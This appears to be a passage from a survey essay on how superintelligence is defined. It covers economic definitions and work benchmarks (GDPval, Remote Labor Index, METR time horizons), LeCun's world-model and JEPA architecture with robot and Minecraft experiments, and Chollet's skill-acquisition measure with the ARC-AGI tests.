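A system that meets the Charter definition could be only slightly better than people at slightly more than half of paid work. An economic definition of superintelligence must specify how much more a system has to do. In a 2023 statement on governing superintelligence, OpenAI's leaders described it as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They also thought that within ten years AI systems might surpass experts in most fields and produce as much as one of the biggest companies of the time.

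Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI or superintelligence in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

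Both descriptions combine skill with quantity. A million copies of a competent bookkeeper might match a large corporation's output without being able to do anything a bookkeeper can't. Bostrom's threshold for collective superintelligence would exclude such a workforce. Amodei's Nobel Prize condition excludes it too, because it sets a minimum level of skill for each copy.

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether superintelligence had to be a single worker. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Developers already use software to help build software. As they automate more of that work, he argued, they can produce new services faster, and eventually the creation of services becomes a service itself. The collection could then perform, at a superhuman level, any task that people want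 done, although no part of it would be a general agent pursuing its own goals. The rapid improvement that Good expected from a machine redesigning itself would come instead from the whole development process.

Drexler also objected that the usual definitions confuse learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Learning and competence are hard to separate in people, but developers can train a system and then deploy a version that no longer learns. Such systems could together meet a definition based on economic work even if none of the deployed versions met one based on learning.

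The hardest jobs for this scheme are those that consist mainly of combining other people's work, such as Ngo's example of a chief executive. If dividing such a job into bounded tasks loses too much, a unified agent would do it better, and customers would have a reason to buy one. The industry has moved partway towards unity, because a single LLM now does work that might have needed dozens of separate services. But companies often run many copies of that model on separate, limited jobs, which is close to what Drexler described.

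### Three ways to measure work

No test covers "most economically valuable work", so researchers sample it. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations done mostly on a computer, such as law, nursing administration and engineering, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with the files needed to do it. Other professionals in the same occupation then judge whether the AI's work is better than, worse than or about as good as a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

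In the first GDPval results, experts rated the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human expert in just under half of the comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. Its 240 projects include animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in the first results, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That result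 is more than a year old and is a poor guide to current models.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to that length. One way to write the curve is:

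p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and p(t) is the agent's chance of success. The "time horizon" h is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on half-hour tasks and 20% of the time on eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty by how long a person needs, and the agent usually finishes much sooner.

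*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that in METR's earlier work, the horizon doubled about every seven months among models released since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the tests to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

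The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, including tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people's times differ from one another.

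| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Office tasks in 44 occupations | Whole freelance projects | Mostly software tasks |
| Who or what decides | Experts comparing two products | Evaluators judging as a client would | Mostly automatic scoring |
| Result | Share of wins and ties | Share of acceptable projects | Task length at 50% success |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Roughly 40% | 1.7% | 2 hours 17 minutes |

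### Why the scores diverge

GPT-5's results in the table differ so much that they seem to come from different models. This is partly because a project fails if any essential part fails. If a project has four essential parts and an agent has an independent 40% chance of doing each one well enough, it will complete the project less than 3% of the time. GDPval tasks can also be long, but they come with explicit instructions and files that are ready to use, so the expert has already done some of the work by deciding what to ask for.

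Task length can't fully explain GPT-5's low score on the Remote Labor Index. On a METR curve with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and b equal to 1, GPT-5 would succeed on about 17% of tasks as long as the median freelance project, but its score on the index was a tenth of that. The type of work must matter as well, since many of the projects call for video, sound or three-dimensional design, while METR's tasks mostly involve code. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

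Results also depend on how the work is scored. METR's older tasks have clear criteria that a program can check, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, also works best where a program can check success, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in those two fields and cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

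METR's 2026 update included work that requires more judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models are rated "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

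The software around a model, called the harness, also affects results because it determines what the model can see, remember and do. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose and adjust a harness before the main test. A freelance project may need a video editor or design program that a coding harness doesn't provide. A low score can therefore reflect missing tools as well as missing ability, though a client would reject the work in either case.

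*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data on the work that OpenAI and Google employees give to AI. Naam extrapolates METR's results to newer models and gets a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. This is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI, and 177 times his estimate for Google.

Agents handle longer tasks on benchmarks than in real work, but the size of the gap depends on how it is estimated. Naam's extrapolation looks too high, because METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success, and the horizon at 80% must be shorter. The 80% standard also makes OpenAI's agents look weaker than a 50% standard would. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, unaided, about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. With b equal to 1, an agent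 that succeeds 80% of the time at 12 minutes would succeed only about 21% of the time at three hours. Success in real work falls much more slowly than this as tasks get longer, which suggests that many short tasks are hard for reasons other than length, such as missing context. At 50% success, the gap would be closer to a factor of ten than a hundred.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index stop at 100%, so as measures of superintelligence they share the drawback of Morris and colleagues' percentiles. The time horizon avoids this because it can keep rising to tasks that take a person months or years. But somebody has to do those tasks first or guess how long they would take, and a task that no person can do can't be given a length.

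### What prices leave out

A task's price is a poor guide to its difficulty. Pay depends on how many people can do a job, how much customers want it done, and sometimes who holds a licence. Looking after a toddler is badly paid but requires common sense, perception and quick physical reactions that engineers find hard to reproduce. Many people were once paid to do arithmetic as human "computers", yet a simple machine can do it. An economic score measures how much valuable work AI can do, and it tracks intelligence only where more valuable work also requires more intelligence.

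People who want to measure AI by the value of its work disagree about which work to include. GDPval selects sectors by their share of GDP, so it represents the existing economy. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call that approach a mistake because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models pay off most. Their benchmark includes chip design, biology and quantitative trading and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% on it in November 2026, eight months after OpenAI reported 83% on GDPval.

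What counts as "most" work also changes as machines take it over. In an economy that spends $60 on bookkeeping and $40 on nursing, an AI that outperforms people only at bookkeeping outperforms them at 60% of valuable work and meets the Charter definition. If competition then cuts the price of bookkeeping by 90%, the economy spends $6 on it and still $40 on nursing. The same AI now outperforms people at only 13% of valuable work, so it no longer counts as an AGI, even though it does bookkeeping as well as before.

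Something like this has already happened in farming, which employed most American workers in 1800. Machines have since taken over most of that work, but they are not generally intelligent. One remedy is to fix the list of jobs and their weights at a certain date, much as Genewein and colleagues limited their experts to 2010 technology. This keeps the standard stable, but the jobs and weights become outdated as the economy changes.

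Davis, writing for the OECD, argues that new technology often changes the whole process instead of doing a worker's old tasks one by one, so tests of human abilities may fail to predict whether it will replace workers. Online booking reduced the need for travel agents without holding a conversation as an agent would. A system can also do most of a worker's tasks well but still be unable to do the job because nobody can safely give it the rest.

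Nilsson's test includes physical work, and the Charter's wording does not exclude it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave it out for practical reasons, so a high score on them supports a narrower claim about work that people can do at a computer. Amodei's definition makes this limit explicit, since his powerful AI has no body, although it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

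The definition excludes unpaid work. Caring for a neighbour's child counts if the neighbour pays, but the same care for one's own child doesn't. The exclusion also affects how highly capable systems are rated. A proof of a famous theorem may have almost no market price, so a system that solved every open problem in pure mathematics might barely raise its score on an economic measure. Under a definition based on general ability, the same result would be strong evidence of superhuman thinking.

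Revenue and profit are even weaker evidence, because a narrow product can earn a lot. Apple made more than $100 billion in profit in its 2025 financial year, mostly from phones and related services. An AI company could make as much with a very good system for placing advertisements. It could also build a system better than any human expert and make less, if rivals sold something similar at cost or the system was expensive to run. Because profit depends on competition as much as on ability, the reported $100 billion threshold is a poor test of intelligence, though it is a reasonable point at which to stop paying an investor.

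## Superintelligence as reasoning with an internal world model

Supporters of the world-model view think an intelligent system must predict the outcomes of its possible actions and use those predictions to choose what to do. In their view, a system that can't do this is not on the path to superintelligence, however many tests it passes. Definitions based on general ability or paid work, by contrast, count a result regardless of how the system reached it.

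LeCun, who left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI, is the best-known supporter of this view. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he said LLMs are useful, handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams, but will not lead to real intelligence. Brodsky reported that he has also said AI can't yet match a house cat, which plans very complicated movements.

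LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. A car that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to discover that taking a bend too fast is dangerous. The teenager can predict this without trying it because they already have a model of how moving objects behave. LeCun suggests that common sense is a collection of such models, which an agent can use to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible.

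This is good evidence that world models reduce the amount of practice needed, but weaker evidence that a machine needs a world model to become very capable, since a machine can practice far more than a person.

### LeCun's six modules

LeCun's paper describes a complete agent made of six modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world from the signals of cameras and other sensors. The estimate can leave out most of the world, since most of it is irrelevant to any one task.

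The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts what will happen next if the agent does nothing or if it carries out a proposed series of actions. The future is partly unpredictable, so the model must be able to produce several plausible outcomes.

The cost module gives every state, real or predicted, a single number that measures the agent's "discomfort". The designers fix one part of this number, the intrinsic cost, and learning can't change it. For a robot it might cover damage, overheating and a low battery. The other part comes from a critic, which learns to estimate future intrinsic costs so the agent doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead.

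The actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost. A short-term memory stores past and predicted states with their costs. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task, for instance by setting subgoals or priming perception to pick out certain objects.

LeCun's design has only one world model, which the configurator adapts to each task, so the agent can use what it learns from one task in others. But the agent can plan only one complex task at a time, which LeCun thinks is also true of people.

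### Planning to move a cup

Suppose a robot's gripper is around a cup, and the robot has to put the cup on a saucer 20 centimetres to the right. One planning cycle goes like this:

1. Perception converts the camera image into a description of the gripper, the cup and the saucer. The cost module calculates the cost of this state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions: close the gripper, lift the cup, carry it 15 centimetres to the right, lower it and let go.
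3. The world model predicts the state after each action. In the last one, the cup is on the table, 5 centimetres short.
4. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states.
5. The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total, repeating steps 2 to 4 as often as necessary. It ends up carrying the cup 20 centimetres.
6. The robot performs the first action, or the first few, and then starts a new cycle with a new image.
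7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which the critic later uses for training.

Because all the modules are differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted cost. In step 5, it can work out that carrying the cup one centimetre further would help, so it doesn't have to try changes at random. LeCun admits that this may fail where costs change abruptly. Grasping is an example, because a gripper that is slightly too far to one side misses the cup.

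Engineers have used this kind of planning, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s. LeCun's version differs in that the agent learns the world model and part of the cost function. He calls this planning Mode 2. Because it is slow, the agent also has a Mode 1, in which a policy turns the current state into an action without simulating anything. The agent can train the policy to copy plans made in Mode 2, so a skill that once needed careful planning becomes automatic.

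The task is harder if the gripper starts away from the cup. A cost that measures only the distance between cup and saucer doesn't fall as the empty gripper approaches the cup, so an agent that looks one or two actions ahead has no reason to reach for it. The agent needs a subgoal, such as getting the gripper around the cup. Finding subgoals is the configurator's job, but LeCun leaves open how the configurator could learn to do this and calls it the "most mysterious" module.

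### Why JEPA predicts summaries

LeCun expected designing and training world models to be the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades to come. One way to train a world model is to show it the beginning of a video and have it predict every pixel of the rest. But nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a network trained to do so will use much of its capacity on details that rarely matter. If several futures are possible and the network can output only one, it tends to produce a blurred mixture of them.

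LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of the missing or future input. Let x be the first part of a video and y the next part. One encoder turns x into a list of numbers, s_x, and another turns y into a list, s_y. A predictor then tries to work out s_y from s_x. Its error is:

E = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

D measures the distance between the real summary and the predicted one, and z stands for whatever x doesn't show about y. If x shows a car approaching a fork in the road, the summaries can describe the car's position and speed and leave out the trees. Then z can have one value for a left turn and another for a right turn, which gives two clear predictions instead of a blur.

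If a JEPA were trained only to reduce this error, both encoders could learn to give the same constant output for every video. The predictor would then always be right, but the summaries would contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. An older way to prevent it is to also train the network to have a large error on mismatched pairs of x and y. LeCun objects that the number of pairs needed can grow exponentially with the size of the summary.

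He prefers to train for four things at once. The summary s_x should contain as much information as possible about x, s_y should contain as much as possible about y, s_y should be easy to predict from s_x, and z should contain as little information as possible. Without the limit on z, z could contain the whole answer, and the predictor would only have to copy it.

VICReg, a method LeCun published with two colleagues in 2021, implements the requirements on information. Each number in the summary must vary by at least a set amount across a batch of examples, which rules out a constant output. The numbers must also be uncorrelated, because otherwise an encoder could meet the first condition by repeating one varying number hundreds of times.

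These rules favour what is predictable, which isn't always what matters. A gambler cares only about how a die lands, which is very hard to predict from the throw. LeCun proposes also training the network to predict quantities that people know to be relevant, which works if somebody knows in advance what the system will be used for.

For longer plans, LeCun would stack JEPAs. The lower ones would predict details over short periods, and the higher ones would predict coarser states over long periods. A driver can't foresee the car's exact path for the next half hour but can say roughly when it will arrive. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) uses the example of making crêpes. The higher level would plan for the ingredients to be mixed, and the lower level would have to find hand movements that achieve this.

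### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, tested a large part of the proposal on real robots. They first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict summaries of the hidden parts. To prevent collapse, they took the correct summaries from a second encoder. They set its parameters to a running average of the first encoder's, instead of training it directly to reduce the prediction error.

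The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of the arm's movements. The recordings included failures and did not indicate what the arm was supposed to do or whether it had succeeded. After learning from internet video what tends to happen, the network learned from the robot data what happens when the arm moves in a certain way.

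The robot gets its goal as a photograph. In a timed test, the system sampled 800 possible actions, predicted the summary that each would produce, and measured how far each prediction was from the summary of the photograph. It then sampled again around the best candidates, for ten rounds in all. After performing the resulting action, it took a new image and planned again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories whose robots did not appear in the training data, and ran ten trials of each task in each one. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded demonstrations.

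| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

With only twenty trials per figure, the smaller differences may be due to chance, such as the system doing better at picking up and placing a cup than at only grasping one. But its advantage over Octo is large on five of the six tasks, even though Octo had trained on over a million robot recordings before it trained on any from this dataset.

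The team also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Choosing each action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, which evaluated ten times as many candidates and so was about 150 times faster per candidate. The robot never grasped the cup when planning with Cosmos. The two models also differ in size and training, so predicting summaries can't explain the whole result. But the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a later analysis that attributes JEPA's success at planning to the combination of predicting summaries and training on actions.

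V-JEPA 2's world model was far from exact. In one test, the arm should have moved 10 centimetres, but the model rated a move of about 5 centimetres in the same direction as best. Because the robot looks again after each action, an error like this adds a step or two but doesn't ruin the attempt.

The researchers still did some of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied photographs of two intermediate goals, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination, and the system switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. They also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. The experiment therefore tested the perception, world model, cost and actor modules of LeCun's architecture, while the researchers performed the configurator's function.

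### Dreamer 4 and Minecraft

An agent can also practise inside a world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that uses this approach for the video game Minecraft. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond, because they first have to gather materials and make a series of better tools.

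*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier Dreamer, the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without learning from people. That version played the real game for up to 100 million steps, and so much trial and error would be impractical for a half-trained robot in a real kitchen. Dreamer 4 instead learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and did not play the game itself until the final test.

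Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video from the players' actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to recognise when they had completed any of 20 tasks. Finally, it practised in imaginary play generated by its own world model, and reinforcement learning strengthened the choices that led to success there.

In 1,000 one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. It was the first agent to get diamonds after learning only from recordings. Hafner and colleagues also built an agent from Gemma 3, a general model trained on text and images. After training on the same recordings, it made the iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Practice in the world model helped most with the hardest steps.

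Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the world model to see whether it responded as the real game would. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat. In the best earlier model, the player could complete only five, and the model tended to fill the scene with structures the player had never built. Dreamer 4's world model still had a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

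Another experiment supports LeCun's idea that machines can learn mostly by observation. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all the video but included the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. This gave 85% of the benefit of including all the actions by one measure of accuracy and 100% by another. When the action data came from only one of the game's three worlds, the model still predicted the effects of actions fairly well in the other two, for which it had only video.

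Dreamer 4 departs from LeCun's plan by taking its summaries from a network trained to reconstruct the image, whereas LeCun argued against models that generate their input. Its success shows that a useful world model can be built on image reconstruction, but not that this approach is better.

The second difference is that when Dreamer 4 plays the real game, its policy picks the next action directly, as in LeCun's Mode 1, rather than simulating several futures and comparing them. People also provide the order of the subgoals. Anyone who requires a superintelligence to reason with a world model must therefore specify whether it has to do so while acting or only needs to have learned from one.

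### Newer JEPA systems

Several 2026 systems work on parts of LeCun's plan that V-JEPA 2 left open. *LeWorldModel* (2026) simplifies training by learning the encoder and predictor together from raw pixels. It has only 15 million parameters, yet it performs about as well as world models built on much larger pretrained networks and plans up to 48 times faster. *RoboJEPA* (2026) instead keeps a frozen V-JEPA encoder and trains the predictor on a much larger mixture of robot demonstrations.

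*LeWAM* (2026) combines LeCun's two modes in a single model, which can act directly or improve its own suggested actions by predicting their results. It avoids collapse by forcing the summaries to follow a bell-shaped distribution, which a constant output can't do. *H-JEPA* (2026) builds the stack of world models that LeCun described, with each level predicting over longer periods than the one below.

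Progress on uncertainty has been slower. LeCun thought representing many possible futures might be one of the hardest problems, and V-JEPA 2's predictor gives only one prediction for each action. According to *From Generation to Simulation*, a version that predicts a range of outcomes has so far been explored only in theory and toy experiments.

These systems mostly control robots or simulated bodies over short periods. They show that the approach works for physical control, but provide little evidence about whether it would also produce the abilities in most definitions of superintelligence, such as outperforming experts at law or mathematics. LeCun hoped that abstract concepts would emerge from predictions at higher and higher levels, but left open whether his kind of reasoning could cover everything that people do.

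### Situation perception

LeCun's paper was about reaching the intelligence of animals and people. Yuan and Chua (2026) make a similar claim about superintelligence in *Situation Perception*. They argue that it requires "situation perception", the ability to build internal simulations of possible worlds, revise them and act on them. This ability has three components: predicting abstractly, compressing long experience into memory, and learning actively by choosing what to try.

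In Yuan and Chua's scheme, the system combines memory with current observations to estimate its situation. It simulates the result of each possible action, acts, and then corrects its model if the actual result differs from the prediction. They stress the difference between predicting what one will observe and predicting what one's own action will cause. For example, a falling barometer can signal a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one.

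They propose three tests:

- The Apple Test asks where an apple will go when somebody lets go of it, and whether the system can extend the answer to unfamiliar objects.
- The Game Test puts the system in a new game without a manual. It has to work out the rules by playing and revise them when necessary, for example if water is deadly in one level and harmless in the next.
- The False-Belief Test asks what another person will do. Somebody who didn't see an object being moved will probably look for it in the old place.

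Yuan and Chua also list five more technical criteria, including keeping track of hidden objects and recovering from wrong predictions. They report no experiments and set no pass marks.

A language model could pass the Apple Test by saying that the apple will fall. Yuan and Chua would not accept this, because describing a fall is different from having an internal simulator that guides action. Passing the test therefore can't establish that a system has situation perception, and someone would still have to examine its internals. The Game Test is more demanding because the system has to act on what it has worked out, but it also measures behaviour.

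They argue that each component is necessary by describing what happens without it. Prediction without memory becomes unstable, memory without prediction is only a database, and a system with both but no active learning is an "inert oracle". The last point is the least convincing as an argument about superintelligence. Many people would call an oracle superintelligent if it answered scientific questions better than any group of experts, even if it never acted and so lacked autonomy.

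### Do errors build up?

LeCun also has a mathematical argument against LLMs. An LLM writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on the earlier ones. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that an answer never recovers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01, this is about 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.00004 for 1,000. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2024 lecture by LeCun that contains this formula and conclude that the errors of such models "diverge exponentially with prediction length".

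The formula assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that 1% of tokens are wrong because the model gets 1% of its answers completely wrong and makes no mistakes in the others. The error rate per token is the same, but 99% of answers are correct however long they are.

It also assumes that errors go uncorrected. If the system corrects 99% of its errors, e falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the chance of success at 1,000 tokens rises to about 0.90. The chance still declines exponentially with length, falling to 0.37 at 10,000 tokens. With this rate of correction, answers can be a hundred times longer before they become as unreliable as uncorrected ones.

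How much errors build up therefore has to be measured. An LLM working as an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. The best public models have a METR time horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success. If a task of that length takes the model 10,000 tokens, the formula gives about one uncorrected error per 14,000 tokens. LeCun's argument is valid for a model that never checks its work, but an error rate of 1% is far too high an estimate for current agents.

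World models also accumulate errors when they use their own predictions as input. Assran and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's predictions became less accurate further into the future, so the robot using it observed its surroundings again after every action. Hafner and colleagues redesigned what their network predicts to keep small errors from accumulating over a long video.

LeCun's hierarchy would also help by reducing the number of steps. A plan with ten coarse steps and a 1% chance of error in each has a 90% chance of being right. An LLM can get some of this benefit by writing an outline first.

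In his 2022 paper, LeCun also objects that LLMs can't search for a course of action and that giving them a goal on the fly is "essentially impossible". This objection is now out of date, because people routinely give LLM agents goals in ordinary language, and the agents pursue them through long series of actions.

### Definition, requirement or route

None of these researchers makes a world model the whole definition of superintelligence. Their claims differ in strength:

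| | Claim | Role of the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Chua | Superintelligence depends on simulating possible worlds and acting on the results | Necessary condition |
| LeCun | Representing future states at several levels of abstraction is essential to intelligent behaviour | Necessary condition |
| LeCun, on JEPA | JEPA may be the best tool for learning world models | Best route |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | World models may help systems adapt quickly, but their goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), requires no particular architecture | Promising route |
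| Hafner and colleagues | World models are a promising way to build intelligent agents | Promising route |

Different evidence would count against each kind of claim. A system that outperformed experts at nearly everything without a world model would refute the claim that one is necessary, but not a definition that required one, because supporters of the definition could refuse to call the system superintelligent. The claim that JEPA is the best route could fail even if every superintelligence had a world model, since a system might acquire one as a by-product of other training, such as learning to predict text.

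## Superintelligence as speed of learning new tasks

Learning definitions rate a system by how quickly it acquires new skills. A machine could outperform experts in dozens of professions only because its developers trained it extensively on each one. It would be close to superintelligence under a capability definition, but might rank below a child under a learning definition. LeCun, who also believes in world models, holds the learning view. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he cites a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget that describes intelligence as "what you do when you don't know".

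### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, gave the learning view a mathematical form in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. The definition accounts for both because developers can use them to "buy" skill, as ARC Prize puts it. A programmer who knows a game can write a good strategy into the system, and a company with enough computers can let the system play a billion times. In either case, a high score at that game is weak evidence of how well the system would do at another.

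With some details left out, the formula is:

I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the skill level required at a task, and w is the value people place on that skill. P is the share of a solution the system starts with, and E is the amount of relevant information it receives while learning. GD is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the training examples don't supply. If the simplest rule that fits the training examples also solves everything in the test, GD is zero and the system gets no credit. Chollet measures P, E and GD by Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program length also used in the Legg-Hutter score. The full formula also averages over the courses of training that could bring a system to the required level.

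Suppose two systems become equally good at a new card game, with w and θ both set to 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. System A started with a tenth of the solution (P = 0.1) and needed little experience (E = 0.4), so it scores 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4), or 0.8. System B started with most of the solution (P = 0.7) but had to see the same lessons many times (E = 1.3), so it scores 0.4/(0.7 + 1.3), or 0.2. The two systems would get the same result on a test of playing strength, but A is four times as intelligent by Chollet's measure.

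Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate a Legg-Hutter score. P is especially hard to estimate for an LLM, because nobody knows how much of a task's solution was in its training text. The result also depends on which tasks people include and how they value them. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that matches human learning efficiency. A superintelligence would presumably have to exceed human efficiency by a wide margin, but the formula includes no threshold.

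*On the Measure of Intelligence* does not count expertise itself as intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Drexler's contrast between the child and the expert explains the doubt. A veteran mathematician who now learns slowly may still prove theorems that no quick student could. Anyone worried about what a powerful system might do next month has reason to care about what it can already do as well as how fast it learns.

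### Games without instructions

Chollet released a test, ARC-AGI-1, with his paper. In this test and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people spend about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle in the first version and 300 seconds in the second.

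ARC-AGI-1 worked as intended for several years. LLMs kept improving at other tests as they grew, but they did badly at this one until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. However, a company can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. In Chollet's terms, this raises the model's skill by giving it more experience, without showing that it learns new tasks more efficiently. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the number code that the benchmark assigns to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

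ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. The player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

The designers tried to hold prior knowledge constant. The games rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers, or conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If such a program existed, the games were probably too similar. The designers made only 25 games public and gave the private ones different mechanics, so that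 practice on the public games would be of limited use.

The score for each level compares the number of actions a system takes, a, with a human baseline, h:

S = (h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player learned earlier. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so the score measures efficiency in moves and leaves out the time and cost of computing between them.

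For the baseline, ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before. The foundation used the median number of actions among those who completed each level. It says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that for each game, at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. The foundation discarded or revised games that failed this standard, so the 100% was guaranteed. Six or more people finished many of the games, but the 100% figure doesn't mean that a typical person could finish them all.

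At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. These results came from 55 games. A system would score about 0.5% if it completed the first of five levels at the human baseline in four of those games, and no other levels. These four models are no longer current, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored far higher in September 2026.

Even at launch, a score below 1% didn't mean that the models learned less than a hundredth as well as people. Squaring the ratio lowers any slow player's score, and the testers stopped a model once it had used five times as many actions as people needed, so a model that would have solved the level on its next move got nothing for it.

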